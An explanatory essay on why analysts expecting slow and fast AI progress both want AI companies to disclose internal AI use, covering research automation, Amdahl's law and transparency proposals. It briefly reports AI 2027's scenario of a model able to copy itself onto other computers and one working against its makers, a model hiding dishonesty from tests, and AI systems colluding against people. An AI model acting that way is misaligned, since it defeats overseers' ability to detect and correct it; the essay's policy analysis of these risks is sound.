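# Why analysts who expect slow and fast AI progress both want disclosure of AI use inside AI companies

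## Two views of AI progress and why AI use inside companies matters to both

AI companies use AI to write code, run experiments and sort through results, sometimes with unreleased models, and much of this work goes into building the next models. The extent of this use matters to two groups of analysts who disagree sharply about the pace of AI progress. The slow-diffusion camp expects AI's effects to arrive over decades, because people and institutions need that long to put a new technology to use. The fast-takeoff camp expects progress to accelerate steeply once AI systems take over AI research. Each camp has a founding text from April 2025, and leading authors from both texts published a joint statement that November.

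### The slow-diffusion view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the slower view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did and remain a tool people can control. They do not consider it minor, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

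They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, sometimes only after firms reorganise and laws change. Each step has its own speed limit, and rapid invention does not raise the limits on later steps. On this view, AI could become much more capable in a few years while its economic effects still take decades.

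The main limit on AI progress is learning from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software can drive in harder conditions, which supply better data for improving the software. That loop took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous, so developers had to expand testing cautiously. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra distinguished two delays: developers have to wait for the failures that a system learns from, and people may not want to be the test subjects in the meantime.

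A hospital example shows what can go wrong without such testing. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal trials but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the trials it had been using the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Ordinary offices pose a milder version of the problem. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds, firms keep other valuable knowledge as trade secrets. AI products may therefore have to learn sector by sector, or even firm by firm.

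Electricity is the historical model. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers before electric power raised productivity much.

Narayanan and Kapoor write little in the essay about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. They expect a gradually growing share of AI development to be automated, with no single moment at which the loop begins. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they had covered the subject briefly because the obstacles that matter lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. But they conceded in a footnote that their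 whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone does achieve recursive self-improvement.

### The fast-takeoff view

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* centres on that loop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote it as a scenario with dated events about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company trains its models primarily to help with AI research, because the first company to automate that research can pull away from its competitors.

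In the scenario, OpenBrain automates coding first. A program usually either works or fails, so the company can score a model's attempts automatically and train it on the successes. "Research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, takes longer to train because the feedback is slower and the data scarcer. But once AI systems do all the coding, they can quickly build the training exercises for research taste too. This leads to a system better than any human researcher, which then designs still better ones. Coding is fully automated in March 2027, and only nine months later an AI far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task.

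The authors track this with the AI R&D progress multiplier, here called the research speed-up, which measures how much faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. At a speed-up of 1.5, one week brings the progress that would otherwise take a week and a half. The figure includes the time experiments take to run, but it covers only better algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a tenfold research speed-up makes AI progress as a whole only about five times as fast.

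| Date in the scenario | Newest system | Research speed-up | How people outside the company learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | OpenBrain releases it |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | A few dozen US officials know its full abilities, as do Chinese spies |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | The US president and his advisers have seen an early version by May |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | OpenBrain releases a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, in July |
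| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | The public hears of it through a leak in October |

Secrecy shapes much of the plot. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 partly because the model might be able to hack other computers and copy itself onto them, and partly because the company would rather use it for research. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute learns nothing. Outside evaluators receive Agent-3-mini one week before its release. The public knows nothing of Agent-4 until a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo with evidence that the system is working against its makers.

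Later in 2025 the same group answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years, and they deny that this requires a sudden break, since progress can be continuous and still very fast. They also argue that barriers to diffusion are much weaker inside AI companies, which face little regulation, understand the technology well and can use their newest models at once. This is the stronger part of their reply, because a company trying out a coding assistant on its own software faces nothing like the sepsis tool's troubles. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has made a compatible observation, published by Microsoft, that software development with AI improves unusually fast because its feedback loops are tight, and that equally fast deployment elsewhere does not follow.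 The weaker part is the claim that a superintelligent system would then clear the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape, because it assumes an ability whose existence Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

### Disagreements within each camp

The labels "slow" and "fast" each cover a range of views. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a Gradient article by other authors, bases its case for slow change on unsolved technical problems as well as social and economic ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's view does not depend on AI research stalling. When disappointment with OpenAI's model GPT-5 won them new sympathisers in 2025, they replied that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough was a reason for people to change their minds about that view.

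*AI 2027* has five authors, whose timelines differed. One of them, Eli Lifland, told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, 2027 was still the single most likely year in the group's forecasts, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could do all the coding of a top engineer was 2030.

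The older term "slow takeoff" adds to the confusion because AI safety researchers used it in earlier debates to describe something very fast. Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, proposed in 2018 to call a takeoff slow if world economic output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes more than twenty years to double. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be much faster than the diffusion over decades that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

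### What outsiders cannot see

Internal use means the use of AI systems by the company that develops them, including models it has not released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) study the internal use of systems available only to their developer. They expect the most advanced AI to exist first inside the companies that build it, and think some systems may only ever be used there. They also quote the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, on how little the public knows about such systems.

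Outsiders cannot tell which unreleased models a company is running, or how much better they are than the ones on sale. Even when a model is released, outsiders learn little about what its developer uses it for, which might be writing routine code, running unattended experiments or choosing what to study next. The research speed-up is even harder to measure, because it compares actual progress with the progress the same company would have made without AI, which nobody can observe.

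Figures about tasks don't show how much AI speeds up research either. Stix and colleagues report that Google has used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. If coding takes up half the time of a research project and AI reduces that half to nothing, the project finishes in half the time, and no further advance in coding can shorten it. *AI 2027* describes an extreme case of this effect, in which OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. *AI 2027* equates these to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet research goes only four times as fast, because other bottlenecks remain and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns.

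### Why public statistics would lag

The usual economic figures might not show a large change inside AI companies for some time. A company that automates its research may keep its staff, so employment statistics may not change. In the AI Futures Project scenario, for example, OpenBrain keeps its engineers to manage the AI systems. Even if a company of a few thousand people dismissed everyone, the loss would be too small to notice in a national workforce of well over 150 million. Pressure on jobs elsewhere begins when other firms can buy the system. In the scenario, the decision to hold back Agent-2 and Agent-3 gives the government more time before job losses. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers in July 2027, after the release of Agent-3-mini, and by then OpenBrain's research has reached ten times its normal speed.

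Productivity statistics compare what an economy produces with the labour and other resources it uses. An unreleased model brings in no sales. National accounts usually value a firm's in-house research at its cost, so a laboratory that made twice as many discoveries on the same budget would barely change the figures.

Adoption surveys cover publicly available tools. They might even be misleading about AI use inside AI companies. Stix and colleagues argue that companies may come to offer customers less to protect a competitive advantage, and outside use could then level off while internal use grew. The two camps also disagree about what existing surveys show. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that AI was reaching mainstream adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Narayanan and Kapoor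 object to counting users without measuring how much they use AI. They note that in August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

In slides for a World Bank conference, published in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan assigns a separate measure to each stage: benchmarks (standard tests) for capabilities, trials with working professionals for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage, when organisations have adapted. Someone who watches only economic indicators will learn about a change in capabilities very late. Both camps would also expect steady employment and productivity while the most capable models stay inside the companies that developed them, so neither can cite that steadiness as evidence against the other.

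### Disclosure to the public, a government or an auditor

Disclosure means passing information out of a company, and its effect depends on who receives it. When a company publishes a figure, anyone, including competitors, can read it and compare it with other evidence. A government can receive details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, such as the hacking ability of an unreleased model, and may have legal powers to act on them. Citizens then have to rely on officials' judgement. An independent auditor examines a company's records or systems in confidence and reports whether they support the company's claims, without releasing the underlying data.

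In the *AI 2027* scenario, senior US officials receive briefings on models that the public does not suspect exist. Some real proposals also do not call for public disclosure. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies describe a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures before using it internally, and share the description with selected recipients, including staff with clearance and the relevant government agencies.

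## The first agreements between opponents, October 2024 to April 2025

Agreement on disclosure began in October 2024, when two writers who had just spent months on opposite sides of a fight over regulation signed a joint proposal. Neither camp published its founding text until half a year later. In April 2025, Narayanan and Cotra found common ground in a different dispute, over how fast AI will change the world.

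### A joint proposal after the veto of SB 1047

In late September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, had criticised the bill, and Kokotajlo had supported it. Two weeks after the veto, they published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in TIME, setting out what they could agree on.

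Ball and Kokotajlo started from the premise that the most advanced AI research had moved into a few large companies, which rarely publish it. The companies say that AI policy should be democratic, but the public cannot deliberate about systems it knows nothing about. Legislators might pass harmful laws out of ignorance, or fail to act when they should. In the worst case, only the companies and a few top US officials would know about a system able to change the world, a situation Ball and Kokotajlo consider incompatible with republican government.

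They propose four measures, which a legislature could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

- When a company first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, by the standards of the company's own safety plan, the public learns of it. The company reveals only that the model has the capability, not how it got there. The federal AI Safety Institute could pass on the news without naming the company.
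- Companies publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Anthropic already did this with the "constitution" for its Claude models, and OpenAI with its "model spec", which describes how ChatGPT should behave.
- Companies publish safety cases, documents that explain why a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least why it won't cause a catastrophe. They may black out sensitive details, and no regulator has to approve the documents.
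- Employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks get legal protection. The final version of SB 1047 serves as the starting point for drafting it.

Only the capability notice would directly reveal what unreleased models can do. Ball gave an example in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a podcast episode that he and Kokotajlo recorded soon after the essay. Anthropic sorts its models into safety levels, and if it became convinced that a new model had moved from level 2 to level 3, it would have to disclose that. But each company sets its own thresholds for the notice, so a company whose safety plan had no threshold for AI research automation would have nothing to report about it.

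Safety cases would also reveal something about capabilities, because the argument that a model is safe often depends on what it cannot do. For GPT-4, Kokotajlo would have accepted a single paragraph explaining that the model was too limited to cause the disasters people feared. The safety case for a much stronger model would need many pages, with experiments. At OpenAI he had heard researchers argue in the cafeteria about whether their training methods produced honest systems or systems that only appeared honest, and he wanted scientists outside the company to be able to join in. The published training goals show how a company wants its models to behave but reveal little about what the models can do. None of the four measures would require a company to report what share of its research was done by AI or how much AI had sped up that research.

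The proposal includes no government audits, so it relies on whistleblowers to reveal when a company breaks its own safety plan. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted employees to report privately to the government, because employees often could not prove a claim without revealing trade secrets. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he stood to lose his shares unless he signed an agreement not to criticise the company. He refused, and after a public outcry OpenAI changed its policy and let him keep them. He thought many employees would take their concerns to the government, but only if the law allowed it.

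The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, objected that a company could get rid of likely whistleblowers or tell fewer employees what it was doing. Ball and Kokotajlo both accepted that this could happen. Ball was relying on the roughly 250 people who, by his estimate, matter most in the field, because companies can't easily do without them and he thought many had the integrity to speak up. But he also believed that companies were compartmentalizing their work more, which limits what employees know and can report.

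### Ball's place in the debate

Ball and Kokotajlo's remaining dispute was about regulation. Ball wanted the companies largely to govern themselves for the next few years, because he doubted that anyone could write good rules for such an uncertain period. He hoped that private evaluators, and perhaps institutions resembling insurers, would keep a check on them. Kokotajlo wanted the government to take some decisions away from the companies. Ball therefore saw better information as a way to manage with fewer rules, while Kokotajlo expected it to help officials write stronger ones later.

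Ball and Kokotajlo were much closer in their expectations of AI itself. Ball thought AI research automation had already begun, and he predicted that within four years he would be able to run 10,000 expert-level AI agents cheaply from his laptop. He expected shortages of computing power to slow progress at some point, but he agreed with Kokotajlo that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade even without enormous new investment in computing. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he believed that institutions take longer to adopt a technology than people expect, so he thought some of the hype and some of the feared risks were exaggerated. But someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive within six years does not represent the slow-diffusion camp. The TIME proposal shows that a critic and a supporter of regulation could agree on transparency, but it does not show whether people with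 opposite expectations of AI could.

### Cotra's fear of late and sudden effects

In April 2025, the magazine Asterisk published a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan. Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought there was a good chance of a very fast transition. She began with Narayanan's claim that AI has to learn slowly from the real world. Games, code and a company's own internal use of AI supply large amounts of training data cheaply, and she asked what would follow if skills learned there carried over to messier work, such as booking travel. Narayanan agreed that such a carryover would count against his view.

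Cotra then described the future that worried her most, in which AI companies would use their systems almost entirely for research into AI and computer hardware. They would sell enough products to keep investors interested, but wouldn't perfect something like a personal assistant, because it is hard to build today and would be much easier once the research had succeeded. After a few years they would have a general and adaptable system, and only then would they use it in the rest of the economy, when people outside the companies had seen nothing since ChatGPT to prepare them for it.

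Narayanan replied that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". He agreed with her account of the companies' strategy, which some executives had stated openly, but thought the market had forced the companies to work much harder on products than they had hoped to.

Narayanan and Cotra disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. Narayanan means that AI will take decades to reach the whole economy, including cautious fields such as medicine and law. Cotra asks where the first severe damage might occur, and people who use AI to do harm do not have to wait for regulators or hesitant customers. Narayanan could therefore be right about how long AI takes to spread even if the danger Cotra describes arrives much sooner.

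She pressed him on why he expected change to be gradual enough to give plenty of warning. He said he thought this was likely by default, and that researchers could help make it so by how they organised their work. Without this assumption, he said, policymaking would be in a very bad position, because any call for burdensome precautions would be like a call to prepare for aliens who might land tomorrow. He said people who want governments to intervene should propose something observable in the real world that changes continuously.

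Cotra imagined outsiders who could see everything that happens inside an AI company, though she doubted that companies would ever agree to this. The outsiders could read the results of internal trials comparing the productivity of staff with and without an AI tool, for research engineers, sales representatives and everyone else. They could also see surveys and logs of how staff used AI. In her example, they notice the company rapidly giving AI systems authority across many kinds of work. The systems reach the level of a team leader, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

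Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. He also strongly supported this kind of transparency.

### What company data would show each of them

Narayanan's answer seems to conflict with his claim that events inside AI companies make no difference to the pace outside. The conflict is mostly explained by Cotra's example, which involves purchasing, sales and team leadership. These are ordinary business functions in which mistakes are expensive and much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. If a company quickly handed them to AI, it would have adapted far faster than Narayanan expects organisations to. Evidence that AI had greatly sped up research might change his view less, since his Knight First Amendment Institute essay with Kapoor separates the pace of invention from that of diffusion. For him, useful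 disclosure would have to cover the authority AI systems have and the work they do outside research.

He supported the idea partly because he thought measurement could make change more gradual. Cotra asked him whether he would support a pause in AI development if a randomised trial found that AI could talk secondary-school students through making smallpox. He hoped that earlier tests would show how close models were getting, so that governments could respond in steps, for instance by tightening controls on the materials needed to make a virus.

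Measurement of this kind gives people earlier notice without slowing AI down, and it is more useful the more often they get the results. During the eight months when OpenBrain's research speed-up rises from 3 times to 50 times, quarterly reports would give outsiders perhaps two readings, and an annual report might give none. If Narayanan is right about the pace, annual figures would be plenty.

His remark about aliens is a less convincing reason to expect gradual change. It explains why governments would struggle to justify precautions against a sudden event, but that doesn't make such an event less likely. Cotra's proposal doesn't depend on the remark. She wanted the measurements because she doubted that change would be gradual.

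Her own reason was that company data would help establish whether what she feared was happening. Usage logs could show how much of a company's AI went into research and how much into products, and whether staff still checked its work. They could also weaken her case, if they showed that AI systems had narrow tasks and little authority. But her fear also depends on how well a system trained inside a company will handle unfamiliar work elsewhere, which no internal record can show. Productivity trials, which compare people working with and without AI, also become harder to run as automation advances, and the comparison means little once AI systems do most of the work themselves.

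### Whether a missing warning means poor measurement

Cotra noticed that Narayanan was relying on a clear warning sign if he turned out to be wrong. Narayanan agreed, and said that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right kinds of measurement.

Narayanan's example from computer security gives the claim some support. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a two-year contest called the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which software attacked and defended computers without human help. Narayanan considered it far more realistic than the usual tests. Repeated regularly, it could have shown whether attackers were gaining on defenders, but it ended in 2016 and, as far as he knew, nobody held it again. Outsiders can also miss a warning that has been measured but not disclosed, as would happen if a company's logs showed AI taking over its research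 and the company kept them to itself.

But some abilities are hard to measure. Cotra suspected that AI systems were unreliable mainly because they lacked a few general abilities, especially noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If those reached human level, AI might become reliable in many fields at about the same time, without the slow learning in each field that Narayanan expects. She had looked for a repeatable test of learning from a few examples and found none that satisfied her. Testers can't tell whether a model is learning something new unless they know what was in its training data, which companies don't disclose. Narayanan mentioned an experiment in which a model had to learn a language from a phrasebook. Cotra replied that the experiment hadn't tested for real fluency, and he agreed that a convincing test should.

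Deception is a harder problem, because a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem that AI can help solve, since better AI also makes deception easier to detect. Kokotajlo was less confident. On The Cognitive Revolution, he described a company that catches its model being dishonest, trains it until the dishonesty no longer appears, and cannot tell whether it has made the model honest or taught it to hide its dishonesty. Repeating the same tests would make the company more confident without showing which had happened.

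Narayanan's claim is also difficult to refute, because after almost any surprise someone can name a measurement that would have predicted it. The claim therefore supports measuring more things in advance, but gives little reason to count on a warning.

### The cost of disclosure and the cost of restriction

Narayanan also argued that disclosure takes away less freedom than alternatives such as limits on open models. Anyone can download and run these models, and their developers cannot take them back. Cotra wondered whether people might discover a dangerous capability in 2027 and wish that governments had restricted open models in 2025.

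Narayanan saw some value in having that option but thought the case for using it in 2025 was too weak. Before restricting anything, he wanted evidence that attackers lack a model's advice rather than materials or other resources. He also thought governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they limited people's freedom because of speculative risks. Powerful companies and scholars with principled objections had united against even SB 1047, which he considered relatively weak. He said transparency rules would also reduce the companies' freedom, but much less. If advocates of regulation couldn't get even those rules passed, he saw little sense in campaigning for something stronger.

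The argument that disclosure is less burdensome than a ban on powerful open models holds up fairly well. A reporting duty would apply to a handful of companies, which could still build and sell their systems. A ban would affect every researcher, business and hobbyist who wanted to use such a model. Narayanan and Kapoor later gave a fuller account of what makes a policy burdensome in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. A disclosure law is somewhat extraordinary by that standard, because it would act before any harm occurred and apply to developers instead of those who misuse their models. But it would restrict very little, and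 a legislature could pass it in the normal way.

Ball worried that disclosure could expose trade secrets, which he considered important to national security and to companies' incentive to do the research. The anonymous capability notice would reduce that risk, though perhaps not by much. The TIME essay names only four companies at the frontier, so competitors could probably guess which of them had something to report. Some companies also resist disclosing much less sensitive information than their internal AI use. According to the Knight Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, Elon Musk's xAI has sought to block a California law that requires disclosures about training data, and the institute has urged a federal appeals court to reject the attempt.

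Disclosure is less burdensome than restrictions, but it cannot replace them. If a model could guide an amateur through making smallpox, reporting this would not remove the model from the computers of people who had downloaded it. Narayanan accepted that some form of pause could be justified if a trial produced compelling evidence and open models lagged well behind the best closed ones, because a pause would then keep the capability from attackers. Better information could therefore lead him to support restrictions that he opposed in 2025. Kokotajlo similarly hoped that transparency would prepare the way for stronger regulation.

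Limits on open models might also leave the public knowing less. Cotra, who was torn about such limits, valued open models because they let outsiders learn about AI's capabilities without a company's permission. Kokotajlo had once opposed making the most powerful systems open, but told the podcast that his concerns about transparency had softened his view.

### Evidence and resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*

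Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, published in the same month as the conversation, argues that government measures against one possible future can make another worse. Keeping powerful AI in few hands might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, the same policy would concentrate the market and make many products depend on a few models, so they would share the same weaknesses. Encouraging open models has the opposite advantages and drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between these policies is unlikely to work, but they call transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk.

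They also reject the usual way of settling such questions, which is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its value and choose the policy with the best total. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but an AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases, and nobody has a precise model of how one would happen. Estimates of its risk are therefore personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. They recommend policies that people with different values can accept and that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

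They believe that research could settle much of the uncertainty about AI systems acting disastrously against their makers' intentions. They compare this risk to that from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further observations settled which. They contrast this with the risk of nuclear war, which depends on events that have not happened yet and which further observation would probably not settle. The comparison supports spending more on gathering evidence, although AI researchers, unlike astronomers, may need a company's consent to study its systems.

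Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. They recommend more funding for research on risks and more monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails. Researchers know little about how attackers use AI, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, draws on news reports, so it reflects which failures the media choose to cover. They also propose joint research by people with opposing views, and they want officials to consider how any AI policy will affect what people can learn. This consideration can favor either open or closed models, since outside researchers can study open models more freely, but companies can more easily monitor how customers use closed ones. The gaps in knowledge they describe are mostly outside AI companies, but in the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan applied the same reasoning to what happens inside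 them.

Their overall strategy is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, and they sort resilience policies into four groups:

| Purpose | Examples | Effect if AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Protection for the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build the ability to respond | Research on risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government | Still useful |
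| Defend against AI risks | Early-warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, whistleblower protection | Still useful |
| Spread AI and control over it widely | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make the system harder to control |

Ball and Kokotajlo had proposed transparency and whistleblower protection, which both fall into groups of policies that Narayanan and Kapoor hope people on every side can support. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour a cautious start on spreading AI widely, provided governments stay ready to change course. Narayanan told Cotra he wanted weaker models in wide circulation so that society could build up something like an immune system against them before stronger ones arrived. Cotra wasn't sure this would work, because it relies on some AI systems to keep others in check, and powerful systems with aims of their own might cooperate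 against people.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* deeply wrong, but says the essay's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons, such as the need to keep defences advancing as fast as adversaries' means of attack. The early agreements were not wholly independent of one another. Narayanan and Kapoor thank Ball and Cotra for comments on drafts of *AI as Normal Technology*, so some of the overlap may reflect conversations among people who were already reading each other's work.

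In a 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete US federal action on measures that both sides supported, including transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

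## The July 2025 workshop on whether company data could settle the dispute

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI research automation in July 2025, three months after Narayanan told Cotra that company data could change his mind. Participants with very different expectations spent a day and a half discussing where this automation might lead and what evidence would show who was right. They wanted more data from inside AI companies but doubted that it would settle the dispute in advance.

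### Who attended and what they discussed

The private workshop brought together researchers, policy experts and forecasters from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They discussed how AI contributes to AI research, how far automation might go, which indicators could show its progress, and what governments might do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) presents the findings. Its 14 authors include Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kapoor took part in the workshop but did not help write the report, though two of its diagrams are adapted from a post of his.

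Helen Toner, who heads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, described the workshop in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Kapoor and Larsen argued through the first coffee break with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. Carlini pressed the others to name the first event on which their forecasts would differ, but they couldn't find one because they expected much the same things in 2026 and 2027. Toner was glad that they agreed but thought it "kind of a bummer", because it meant that nobody could easily tell beforehand whether a self-improvement loop was coming. The failed search led to a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

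Participants largely agreed that companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them, and that the models helped most with coding. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments (simulated tasks on which future models practise), far more than he could have made himself.

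Toner and colleagues acknowledge a study in which AI slowed some experienced programmers down. Like the AI Futures Project, they think AI companies are better placed than most to benefit from AI. The workshop anecdotes support that view, but they describe tasks that suited AI and don't show how much faster research as a whole was going.

### Four models of AI research automation

Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, or slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues cite *AI as Normal Technology* as an example of the second view, although its forecast does not depend on progress leveling off.

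The two groups often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four such models.

In the **explosion** model, AI takes over a growing share of AI research. At first it makes researchers perhaps 20 percent more productive. As better systems handle harder tasks, the gain rises to 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold. Some tasks take longer to automate, but by then research is moving so fast that AI soon masters them too. People end up doing almost none of the work and understanding little of it.

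In the **fizzle** model, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. AI's extra effort is not enough to make up for this, so its abilities level off fairly early.

In the **Amdahl's law** model, AI automates only certain activities, such as writing code and running experiments. People still have to devise new research programmes or operate data centres, and that work limits how fast the whole process can move. Progress stays manageable and people remain closely involved.

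The **expanding pie** model allows for much faster progress, with people remaining central to the work. Each time AI takes over some of the work, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. On the podcast, Toner compared this to the history of programming. People no longer punch cards or write most software in the processor's instructions, and they have moved on to work that earlier programmers had no time for.

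Toner thought two questions lay behind much of the disagreement: whether AI will eventually do everything that human researchers do, and, if it does, how soon something else will hold progress back. In the Amdahl's law and expanding pie models, people always have something left to do. In the explosion and fizzle models, research can become fully automated, but progress keeps accelerating after that only in the explosion model.

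### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law dates from 1967 and is named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* explains it with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Buying ready-cut vegetables reduces the chopping to one minute, but the total time only falls from 60 minutes to 46.

For a research project, let *f* be the share of the original working time that AI automates and *s* the speed-up of that part. Then:

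overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, an overall speed-up of about 3.6. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 20 days, so when *f* is 0.8, no value of *s* can raise the overall speed-up above 5.

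| Share of work automated | Overall speed-up if that work goes 10 times as fast | Upper limit, however fast it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The limit rises slowly at first and then very steeply, so most of the possible acceleration comes from automating the last few percent of the work. This may be one reason Carlini's search failed. While people still do a fifth of the work, someone who expects an explosion and someone who expects a permanent bottleneck can both predict a modest speed-up. Their forecasts differ only when AI either takes over the remaining tasks or fails to.

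The formula assumes that the same people keep doing the remaining work at the same pace. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, points out that once AI does 95 percent of the tasks, all the human researchers can move to the other 5 percent, which then get 20 times as much effort as before. This could raise the limit considerably. But 20 times as many people rarely finish a job 20 times as fast, and extra staff don't shorten a training run that takes months.

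How much a bottleneck matters therefore depends on how well other resources can make up for it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones includes this factor in a model of AI's effect on research, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. For software, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) estimates that the elasticity of substitution between AI-written code and human review is 0.25. Elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means that extra code achieves little unless people also review more of it. This supports the Amdahl's law model for releasing software, which is only part of AI research.

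### Why the share of code is not the share of work

Amdahl's formula uses the share of working time that AI automates. A company's report of how much of its code AI wrote does not give that share, because writing code is only part of the work. Toner and colleagues divide AI research roughly between engineers, who implement experiments, fix bugs and keep the experiments running, and scientists, who form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. If writing code takes 30 percent of a team's time and AI does 90 percent of it, AI has automated 27 percent of the work, and the overall speed-up cannot exceed a factor of about 1.4.

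AI may also write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90 percent of the code would be less than twice as productive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives several reasons why more code at Anthropic might not mean proportionally more research (METR 2026). AI may need more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. It may speed up the writing of unimportant code more than twentyfold, but that code could be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as the usual code. Researchers may also produce code that contributes nothing, because they enjoy making things with AI.

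For example, if an engineer writes the same useful code as before and AI adds nine times as many lines, each worth a tenth as much, then AI has written 90 percent of the code. The amount of code has grown tenfold, but its total value has risen by only 90 percent.

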